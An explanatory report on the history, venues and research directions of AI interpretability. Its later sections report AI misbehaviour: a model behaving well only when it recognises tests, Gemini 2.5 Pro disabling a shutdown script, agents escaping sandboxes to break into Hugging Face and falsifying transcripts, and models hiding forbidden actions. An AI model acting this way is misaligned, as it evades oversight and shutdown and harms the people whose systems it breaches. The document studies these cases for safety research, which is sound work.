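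The newer group began with image models. In March 2020 Chris Olah and others at OpenAI started a series of online articles about circuits, small groups of connected neurons that do one job. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from heatmaps of important pixels, which many researchers had come to distrust. The approach was new in computer vision. But in 2021, after some of the team had moved to Anthropic, the series turned to language models, which the older group had been studying with similar methods for about five years.

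The two groups knew little of each other. An earlier count by Saphra suggests one reason: at ICML 2020, over three times as many papers referred to the main computer vision conference as to any ACL conference. Many of the newcomers also came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. They often worried that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival and hoped that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their work only on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops.

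Saphra and Wiegreffe find that "mechanistic" now has four meanings:

- research that identifies the causal steps inside a network between input and output;
- any research on a model's internals;
- any research by people from the newer community;
- all interpretability research, especially on language models.

A probe that detects illness from one layer's activations is mechanistic in the second sense but not the first, and whether it is mechanistic in the third sense depends on who trained it.

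### Why the newer community stayed out of journals

Some members of the newer community opposed publication on principle, arguing that a better understanding of models would help companies build more capable and more dangerous ones. Others wanted more contact with academics. ACL's policy on preprints, which it has since changed, also discouraged submissions. The newcomers may also have misread the academics' absence from the forums as a lack of interest, when many academics didn't know the discussion was going on.

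One advantage of forums is that readers can see objections alongside the results. Sam Marks's objection to Google DeepMind's test of SAE probes, for example, is on the same page as the result, and so is the team's reply. Reviewers of a journal paper may raise equally good objections, but readers often never see them. But nobody on a forum has to respond, and those who do tend to share the author's background.

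### Complaints of reinvention

When the newer group began submitting papers to academic conferences, several NLP researchers complained publicly that it was ignoring their work. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, criticised one paper for not engaging with about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

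In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another to find out which ones change the answer. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the newer community, credited the method to a paper from that year, although two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. He classed the method as mechanistic interpretability but did not class the paper that way.

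The missing citations matter for more than credit because the older literature contained warnings. By 2019, NLP researchers had found that many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random word representations than from trained ones, and Hewitt and Liang had proposed control tasks. Seven years later, Korznikov and colleagues found much the same problem in SAEs. Some popular guides to the field start their language model reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so students who rely on them could easily miss the earlier warnings.

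Saphra and Wiegreffe were both publishing in the older tradition by 2019, so they aren't neutral observers. Their evidence for the complaints is mostly social media posts, not a count of papers that left out relevant work. They do give the newcomers credit. Anthropic's early work on language models explained how pairs of attention heads work together, where earlier studies had mostly described heads one at a time. The newer community also more often backs its claims about attention with causal tests.

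### Why academics took up the name

Many academics now call their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this largely to financial and social reasons. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good, had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability, and doctoral applicants were asking specifically to work on it. Using the term also signalled that an academic was following the newer community's discussion. Academics could adopt the term for any of these reasons without changing their methods.

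The communities have since grown closer. Saphra and Aaron Mueller are both on the senior committee of the New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop, whose third meeting was scheduled for August at Boston University (NEMI, 2026). Mueller also helps to organise BlackboxNLP, whose topics include feature attribution. The heatmaps that Olah wanted to distinguish his work from are a form of feature attribution.

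### What a workshop paper has been through

The newer community's main academic meeting is the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, held at ICML in 2024, at NeurIPS (another large machine learning conference) in 2025, and at ICML again in 2026. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno say in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that the 2025 meeting attracted over 600 people.

The number of submissions is less certain. Researchers have mentioned more than 140 for 2024 and about 800 for 2026, of which fewer than 200 were accepted. The organisers' 2026 announcements predate the deadline, so they can't confirm that year's figures. If the figures are right, submissions rose almost sixfold in two years, and the workshop rejected at least three in four papers in 2026. Other subjects are growing too. ICML received 247 workshop proposals in 2026, up from about 150 a year earlier, and chose 44.

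Acceptance at this workshop meant different things in 2024 and 2026. The workshop is non-archival, so it publishes no official proceedings and authors can still publish their papers elsewhere. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) used double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's names, and turned away papers that a reviewed conference or journal had already accepted. In 2026 it welcomed work at any stage, including papers that the main ICML conference had accepted, according to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026). A poster at the 2026 meeting might therefore have passed a major conference's review or only the workshop's.

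These rules suit a meeting where people come to learn. Students can see finished and half-finished work in one room, and the 2024 call also invited position papers and clear explanations of difficult ideas. But at three reviews per paper, 800 submissions would need 2,400 reviews. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) asked people who had written a mechanistic interpretability paper to help review. They know the methods well but may share the authors' habits, such as training an SAE with only one seed.

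BlackboxNLP is smaller and more formal. Its *Accepted Papers* list has 28 full papers for 2025. Full papers go through double-blind review and enter the permanent ACL collection, and authors can't publish them elsewhere. The workshop also takes two-page abstracts of unfinished or published work, which it selects without double-blind review.

### 13 papers or 160?

Counts of published papers confirm the growth but differ widely on the size of the field. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) used software to extract keywords from main-track papers at five large AI conferences, including ACL, ICML and NeurIPS. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for "mechanistic interpretability". *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) counted papers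 on "interpretability and analysis" at two conferences, ACL and EMNLP.

| What was counted | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mechanistic interpretability" in Web of Science | 9 | 23 | Not counted |
| "Mechanistic interpretability" at five AI conferences | 13 | 27 | 100 |
| All papers at those five conferences | 12,121 | 14,399 | 19,800 |
| "Interpretability and analysis" at ACL and EMNLP | 160 | Not counted | Not counted |

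In 2023 the two language conferences had 160 papers on interpretability and analysis, while the five AI conferences, including ACL, had only 13 labeled "mechanistic". Most of the difference must come from how the two counts define relevant papers. Mosbach and colleagues include any paper whose main aim is to deepen understanding of how language systems behave or work, even if it doesn't examine activations. The keyword count can miss a paper that trains SAEs but doesn't use the keyword.

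Kowalska and Kwaśnicka call this second problem "exclusion". It is severe in Web of Science, partly because such databases don't list blogs and forums. They also describe the opposite problem, "broadness", in which a search returns papers on mechanisms in medicine or physics. These papers made up most of the results in PubMed, a medical database. Counts from a single database can also vary. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report a total of 24 papers for one Web of Science search in April 2025, but their yearly figures for the same phrase add up to 35 for 2022 to 2024 alone.

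Workshop figures, by contrast, can count a paper more than once, because the same work might appear as a forum post, a poster at the ICML workshop and a NeurIPS paper.

The trend is more reliable than the totals. Papers with the "mechanistic" label rose from 0.11% of all papers at the five conferences in 2023 to 0.51% in 2025, so the field grew much faster than AI research as a whole. Some of this growth is probably academics relabelling their work, but relabelling can't easily explain all of it, because the plain keyword "interpretability" also reached 4.4 times its 2022 level while the total number of papers little more than doubled. Khanbayov and Kurban expect 300 to 500 mechanistic papers a year by 2027. Their forecasts deserve caution, because only 19 of the 71 topics that their method flagged using data up to 2022 later tripled.

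### Who uses the findings

To test whether interpretability research had grown mostly through its own papers citing each other, Mosbach and colleagues built a citation network of 185,384 papers. The network includes everything published at ACL and EMNLP between 2018 and 2023, plus the works those papers cited and the works that cited them.

Researchers compared subfields using the citation success index, the chance that a random paper from one group has more citations than a random paper from another. Suppose two interpretability papers have 10 and 2 citations, and two translation papers have 5 and 1. The interpretability paper has more citations in three of the four possible pairings, so the index is 75%. It would still be 75% if the first paper had 10,000 citations, so one famous paper can't distort the result. For papers published in 2023, the index for interpretability against machine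 translation was 57.1%. Only papers on ethics and on large language models did better than interpretability that year.

Most citations of interpretability papers came from other subfields, but the same was true of papers in other subfields. The finding is also uncertain because a classifier estimated the subfield of most papers in the network. On two sets of papers with known labels, it separated interpretability from other work with 78% and 88% accuracy.

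The team also surveyed 138 people in NLP, 61% of whom didn't work on interpretability. Of these, three in five said interpretability gave them research ideas, and 65% said it changed how they thought about models' abilities and limits. Most respondents thought progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability, but not impossible. People who worked on interpretability or read a lot of it rated its effect on progress lower than others did, perhaps because they know the average paper better, while outsiders mainly see the famous ones. The team advertised the survey partly through its own networks, so people who like the subject may be overrepresented.

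When the researchers read 556 papers closely, they found many new methods that grew directly out of interpretability findings, but the most influential papers from other subfields cited such findings without depending on them. Almost a third of the survey's respondents considered interpretability unimportant for engineering large language models, the lowest rating among the five areas in the survey. Respondents wanted clearer recommendations, more standard and robust methods, and more work with other disciplines. The citation data end before Gemma Scope and most of the SAE research described above, so they can't show whether the newer tools have done better. Alibaba's use of SAEs in training is the kind of application that respondents thought was lacking.

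### A place for repeating old experiments

Researchers have had little reason to repeat someone else's interpretability study, because conferences prefer new findings. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) acknowledges that such work is hard to publish and opens a track for it. Papers can be up to six pages and go through double-blind review. They should reproduce an established result and add something, such as a random baseline, a measure of the effect's size, or a test on another model or dataset.

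For the related Reproducibility Challenge, BlackboxNLP (2026) suggests four kinds of project:

- strengthening the baselines, including random and trivial ones;
- removing parts of a method one at a time to find out which of them produce the result;
- trying the method on new models or tasks;
- changing how the original study measured success, for example by asking people whether the explanations help them.

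The organisers explicitly welcome negative results. These instructions cover comparisons with a random baseline and with a simpler method, two of the five checks used in these cases. Neither call specifically asks for repeats with different seeds, although the SAE results suggest that such repeats are among the most informative things to try.

The criticism on the challenge's reading list had been scattered across different outlets. Two of the seven works are LessWrong posts, and three, including *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, appear only as preprints. Academics and the LessWrong community once did not read each other's work, but this academic workshop refers its participants to LessWrong.

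The workshop met in Budapest at the end of October 2026, so it is too early to judge whether the track has changed how people work. A broader scheme at NeurIPS, the ML Reproducibility Challenge, already has papers. Its *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists 16, all of which had first passed review at a journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. At least four re-examine interpretability work. Two teams independently chose the same study of bilinear MLPs, simplified network blocks that researchers can analyse from their weights alone. One of these teams won an Outstanding Paper Award. A third team revisited SAEs for CLIP, a model that links images with text, and a fourth revisited a method for making CLIP's visual explanations clearer. A prize and a NeurIPS presentation give a doctoral student a much better reason to repeat an experiment than a forum post does.

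### Whether review produces caveats

The evidence is too thin to say whether peer review makes authors state the limits of their methods. The rules don't always require it. BlackboxNLP's call for papers, for example, makes a limitations section optional. Individual cases are mixed. Simon and Zou's protein study was peer reviewed at *Nature Methods* and has a random baseline but no repeats with other seeds. Anthropic's papers on natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens were not published in a journal, yet they discuss the methods' limits at length.

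These examples don't make a fair comparison. A paper on a company's website has no page limit, so its authors have room for every caveat. Careful researchers may also prefer certain venues, in which case the effects of their habits would be wrongly attributed to the venue. A better test would compare the first preprints of many papers with the versions published after review, and count the controls and warnings added. InterPLM would be a good paper to include, because public reviewers asked for specific extra tests of the preprint.

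Outside criticism can change a paper, as Dehaene and Naccache's questions about the Jacobian lens did. Anthropic chose those critics, but an editor can choose reviewers the authors would rather avoid. Review probably helps most when a reviewer already knows which check to ask for, so there is good reason to have NLP researchers who remember the probing debates review papers on SAEs.

Even strict conference reviewers assess only the paper, not the model cards, tutorials and sample code from which many users learn a method. Those materials mostly omitted the Gemma Scope warnings.

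## What the spread adds to safety research

As interpretability papers became common in workshops and journals, two of the companies that had made the subject famous changed their research goals. Google DeepMind announced its new direction in December 2025, and Anthropic explained its own on 3 December 2026. Both teams now work less on explaining whole networks and more on specific problems in current models, such as deception. Many university groups have therefore adopted tools that their developers were reconsidering.

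AI safety research needs people who can investigate a model, methods that work, and access to the models that might be dangerous. The spread of interpretability has clearly increased the number of people who can do this work. It is less clear how much the spread has improved the methods, and it has done little to widen access to those models.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

The ambitious aim of mechanistic interpretability was to reverse-engineer a network almost completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why their team at Google DeepMind gave this up as its main goal. They were disappointed with the field's progress, including their own. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) still left large errors. Experiments that disable one part of a network tend to be misleading because another part may take over. The most worrying behaviour was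 also now found in large models that reason at length and use tools, where most existing techniques struggle.

Under the new approach, researchers choose a safety problem, find a "proxy task" on today's models that measures progress towards solving it, and try the simplest methods first. The team's main example came from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction for this recognition. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, it misbehaved in about 8% of cases. SAEs, which the field had spent years on, did no better than this subtraction.

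Steering can have side effects, so the 8% is not a reliable measure of how the model behaves in real use. Several other directions also stopped the model from mentioning tests, but didn't bring out the bad behaviour.

Another of the team's examples did not require access to the model's internals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems when it received a warning that the machine would shut down before the model finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and found confusion about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to give shutdown absolute priority, the model always complied.

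Nanda and colleagues still use SAEs to discover unexpected things in a model, but they no longer count a smaller reconstruction error as progress. They also hold studies of toy models and tiny language models, such as GPT-2 Small, to a higher standard, because quirks of those models may not carry over to larger ones. This affects universities more than companies, because many universities can afford only small models. The team doesn't ask everyone to adopt its approach, and calls full reverse engineering one bet among several.

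### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on breaking models into understandable components and describing how they interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has shifted substantially towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It still does some basic science, including research on how models generalise from their training.

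A model's written reasoning may be becoming a worse guide to what it is doing. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, the method that explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown will work less often, and investigators will more often have to look at activations.

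The other main reason is that models have caused real incidents. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was representing when it acted, which may not be clear from its output.

Both companies moved towards practical work, but for partly different reasons. Google DeepMind emphasised that the ambitious programme had delivered little, while Anthropic emphasised how much it now needs information from inside its models.

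### The case for full understanding

A researcher on OpenAI's interpretability team published a personal defence of the ambitious aim of understanding how neural networks work, using debugging as the main example. Knowing how a program works lets an engineer trace a fault to its source instead of guessing from the output. The same knowledge of a neural network might let researchers tell an honest model from one that is only behaving well for now.

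A critic of this defence replied that no one could hold all the detail of such a system in mind. Even a reliable answer to one narrow question requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the network undermines it, and self-repair makes that difficult. The critic argued that if the goal is only a better-supported answer than simpler methods give, it hardly differs from pragmatic interpretability. The critic still wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue, because they may be more likely to work on future systems that differ greatly from today's. The two sides disagree more about what to call the goal than about which projects to support.

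In the comments under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, readers disagreed about how science progresses. One argued that plans built around impact within ten years steer people away from major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. Another answered that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. A third pointed out that open-ended curiosity had also helped produce the AI systems people now worried about. A long-time critic of the field thought its disappointing results had been foreseeable for years.

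*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticizes the use of proxy tasks. Studying the inside of a model takes extra work, but the pragmatic approach requires it to beat methods that skip this work. Research then continues if it does well on the task, even though it may not have produced the most understanding. This risk is real, but a task can be designed to test understanding. Nanda and colleagues recommend a task in which one team trains a model to have a hidden goal and another team tries to discover it. Even then, the second team might succeed by questioning the model cleverly, without learning anything about the mechanism.

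### Nick Cammarata's essay

The ambitious side gained unexpected support in autumn 2026 from Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, worked with Chris Olah on the first studies of circuits at OpenAI. He argues that he and other researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, the idea that networks store unrelated concepts in overlapping directions. If he is right, researchers can study a model's own neurons directly instead of training an SAE to untangle them.

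The original evidence came mostly from InceptionV1, an old image model. One famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now says the neuron detects a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. In another example, a car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs in a way that let later layers recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses the combination.

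The retraining experiment is stronger evidence than either example. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture but kept the same size and training data, and 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also generally readable. The smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, and didn't combine unrelated concepts.

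The evidence for language models is more preliminary. In Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and estimated that about 90% have one main job and 7% have two related ones. Researchers don't yet understand another 2% to 4%. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Part of the difference comes from what counts as one job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata treats this as ordinary generalisation, but a stricter judge might call it two jobs. He warns that the percentages depend on such choices and shouldn't be taken as precise.

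Other researchers were divided. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how top models work internally, and Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because knowing what most neurons respond to is very different from knowing how billions of connections combine them into a decision. Cammarata agreed that some enthusiasts had taken his claims too far and that the role of combinations of neurons is still an open question.

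Goodfire also published a more technical study of neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong writer testingthewaters (2026) reports one of its results, that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. On a typical input, the model therefore seems to need only a small share of its neurons to predict almost as well. But the average increase can be small even if errors are large on rare inputs, including dangerous ones. The writer also points out that outsiders can't tell whether the results apply to laboratories' models with secret architectures.

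If Cammarata is right, small groups would benefit most. Every open model comes with its neurons, so these groups would no longer have to pay to train SAEs or worry that a new SAE seed would change the features.

### Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models. OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, then spoke several times with Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The outlet's companion piece, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work and that the companies discussed a purchase or a partnership.

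On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would assess the company's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring on site. The other three, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, all evaluate AI systems. The arrangement lets outside interpretability researchers work inside a frontier laboratory without becoming its employees.

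Outside evaluators' access has limits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the project and praises the choice of evaluators, but argues that the project falls short of Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

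Goodfire's independence is also open to question. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has invested in Goodfire, and OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion. OpenAI's rules for assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so readers of Goodfire's eventual findings can look for those disclosures.

### More researchers, and more critics

On the most optimistic view, outside adoption gives safety research a larger pool of skilled people and more independent criticism than laboratories can easily produce alone. Thousands of people can practise interpretability on open models at little cost, and some will become good at it. Outsiders also have less reason to defend a method, so they are more likely to find its flaws.

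The history of SAEs largely supports the claim about flaws. In May 2024, on the day Anthropic published its SAE results for Claude 3 Sonnet, an outside critic objected in *EIS XIII* that the work relied on selected examples and had not shown that SAEs could compete with other methods at diagnosing and debugging models. Google DeepMind's own disappointing test came ten months later. EleutherAI ran the tests of seeds, and a group in Russia ran the tests of partly random SAEs. Google DeepMind cited other groups' results when it cut back its SAE research. Its next set of SAEs included repeats with different seeds, perhaps partly because of such criticism.

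Frontier laboratories also did some of this work. Google DeepMind ran one of the most influential tests and published the result, which was unfavorable to its own method. The best critical work has often combined an outsider's time with a laboratory's experience. For example, Kantamneni and Engels, who led the broad comparison of SAEs with simple probes, were at MIT, but two of their co-authors were Google DeepMind researchers.

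Figures for the number of researchers are rough. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024) called mechanistic interpretability a small field that was growing quickly. Robert Wiblin, introducing a podcast interview with Nanda, said the field had grown from a handful of people to hundreds in five years. Nobody seems to have published a proper count, let alone one that separates safety researchers from everyone else. Sharkey and colleagues' survey of open problems gives some idea of where the leading researchers worked in January 2025. Of its first 25 listed authors, five were affiliated with Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and the rest worked at nonprofits, universities and smaller organisations.

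There is no systematic record of where people trained on open tools later found jobs, but author lists reveal several moves into laboratories:

- Subhash Kantamneni became one of the lead authors of Anthropic's paper on natural language autoencoders (NLAs), while Josh Engels joined Google DeepMind's team and co-wrote its pragmatic manifesto.
- Bilal Chughtai, the second author of the survey of open problems, was at Apollo Research when it appeared and was also on the Google DeepMind team by the end of 2025.
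- Christina Lu led a project on the "assistant" personality of chatbots through MATS, a programme that matches new safety researchers with mentors, and later appeared among the Anthropic authors of the NLA paper.

These names show that outside work can lead to a safety job, but not how often it does, because people who left the field don't appear on these author lists. A move into a laboratory also doesn't always increase the world's capacity for safety research. When a company hires one of the best outside critics of its methods, that researcher gains access to frontier models but can no longer criticise the company freely.

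### Working without the frontier models

A more pessimistic view is that outsiders have plenty of skill but nothing important to use it on. The behaviour that worries safety researchers tends to appear first in the newest models, whose internals only their makers can examine. Researchers at Anthropic could study how Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests because they had the model. Nanda and colleagues looked for strange behaviour in Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning records, which no university has. They attribute some of the success of Lindsey's team to being among the first to examine new frontier models and to having private training data.

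*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated the July incident. They spent six days at OpenAI working from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity and written reasoning, but couldn't run the main model involved. The agents had looked into ways to falsify these transcripts, and METR found at least small-scale tampering in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and found neither "activation" nor "interpretability" in it.

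But better access for outsiders would not have solved this problem by itself. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't use the model either. As Henry acknowledges, interpretability tools may not have been good enough to explain many agents working over long periods.

Outsiders can partly get around the lack of access by training an open model to show the behaviour they want to study. One technique trains the model on invented documents that describe the behaviour. Because the researchers put the behaviour there, they know what their analysis should find, which they wouldn't know with a natural case. But an implanted hidden goal may be easier to find than one that developed during ordinary training. Open models have also become much larger. Goodfire reports studying neurons in models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

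A finding on open models helps with closed ones only if it carries over, and the evidence on this is mixed:

| Finding or method | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with directions from contrasting prompts | Worked on GPT-2 and Llama models from 2023 | Worked in the audit of Sonnet 4.5 |
| Features for names the model knows or doesn't know | MATS trainees found them in Gemma 2 | Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
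| False claims by NLAs as training continues | Increased in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus | Stayed roughly flat in Claude |
| Hidden intermediate steps in the Jacobian lens | Outsiders replicated several experiments on Qwen | Anthropic found them in Claude first |

Nobody has published a list of which open-model findings held on closed models and which failed. Only the companies could compile a full one, and they have little reason to announce that an outsider's result didn't work on their product, so the published successes probably make open models look more representative of closed ones than they are.

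Even so, the first two rows are hard to reconcile with the claim that outside work adds almost nothing. The simple steering method that beat SAEs on Sonnet 4.5 came from public work on much smaller models. The pragmatic approach may also make outside work easier because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, simple techniques need less computing power. Someone with ordinary access to Gemini could have run the shutdown study.

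### Science and products before safety

Much of the outside work described here was not meant to make advanced AI safer. Biologists want to understand proteins, doctors want reliable diagnoses, and Alibaba wants better models. One view is that this work should not be judged by its contribution to AI safety, because a new hypothesis about an enzyme, for example, is valuable even if it doesn't help anyone detect a deceptive chatbot.

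Nobody has counted how much outside interpretability research addresses safety. The tables in the sections on medicine, biology and languages compare 17 studies, 15 of them from outside Google. Only one of the 15, Faruna's work on refusals in Nigerian languages, is about whether a model complies with harmful requests. These cases aren't a random sample, so one in 15 is not an estimate for the field. To get a better estimate, two people could classify a random sample of all the papers that cite a widely used release such as Gemma Scope.

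What the spread adds to safety research would also depend on what counts as safety. The endoscopy researchers who found that their model treated surgical instruments as a sign of health were protecting patients from an AI system that had learned the wrong rule. Safety researchers worry about the same kind of failure in language models, although the endoscopy model's failure didn't involve deception.

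Applied research can help safety indirectly because scientists in applied fields often have better ways to check an explanation than safety researchers do. For example, gene experiments exposed a weakness in Kendiukhov's cell-model features that was not apparent from their biological labels. Safety researchers have no comparable database or laboratory experiment for checking a feature labelled "deception", so the failure in cells is a useful warning. But it can help only if safety researchers read the biology, and there is little evidence of how often they do.

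Some applications may make safety harder. A company that uses interpretability to improve its models can release more capable ones sooner, as early opponents of publication feared. Alibaba's improvements were useful but probably did not change the pace of AI development much.

### A step behind the laboratories

Outsiders may also learn each method just as the laboratories lose interest in it. Google DeepMind cut back its basic research on SAEs in spring 2025, then released its largest set of them that December. Many of the most careful outside studies of SAE seeds and random baselines appeared in 2026. Nanda and colleagues advise newcomers that they can have a large impact much more easily by studying reasoning models than by studying SAEs, which many people already work on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before outsiders could try the method.

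The gap has narrowed for recent methods. Outsiders were running the Jacobian lens on open models within days of its release, and improvements from outside have also reached the laboratories. The lens averages over many positions in a text, some of which add mostly noise. Anthropic's October *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a better version from its fellowship programme, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations, calculates a separate table for each group and gives the noisy groups little weight. It also uses the R-lens, an improvement for the earlier layers that had already appeared on the public forum LessWrong. The J++ lens came about three months after the original release, and the team also published its code and finished lenses.

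Laboratories haven't entirely abandoned SAEs either. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a fellowship project on a new kind of SAE that averages over a whole turn of a conversation. Google DeepMind still uses SAEs for discovery, as do many biologists. Research on unstable features matters to those biologists whatever the laboratories do.

A laboratory's loss of interest in a method is weak evidence that the method has no more to offer. Many researchers stopped studying single neurons and turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and Cammarata has now gone back to neurons. Whether or not he is right, research groups that had kept studying neurons would now have useful experience.
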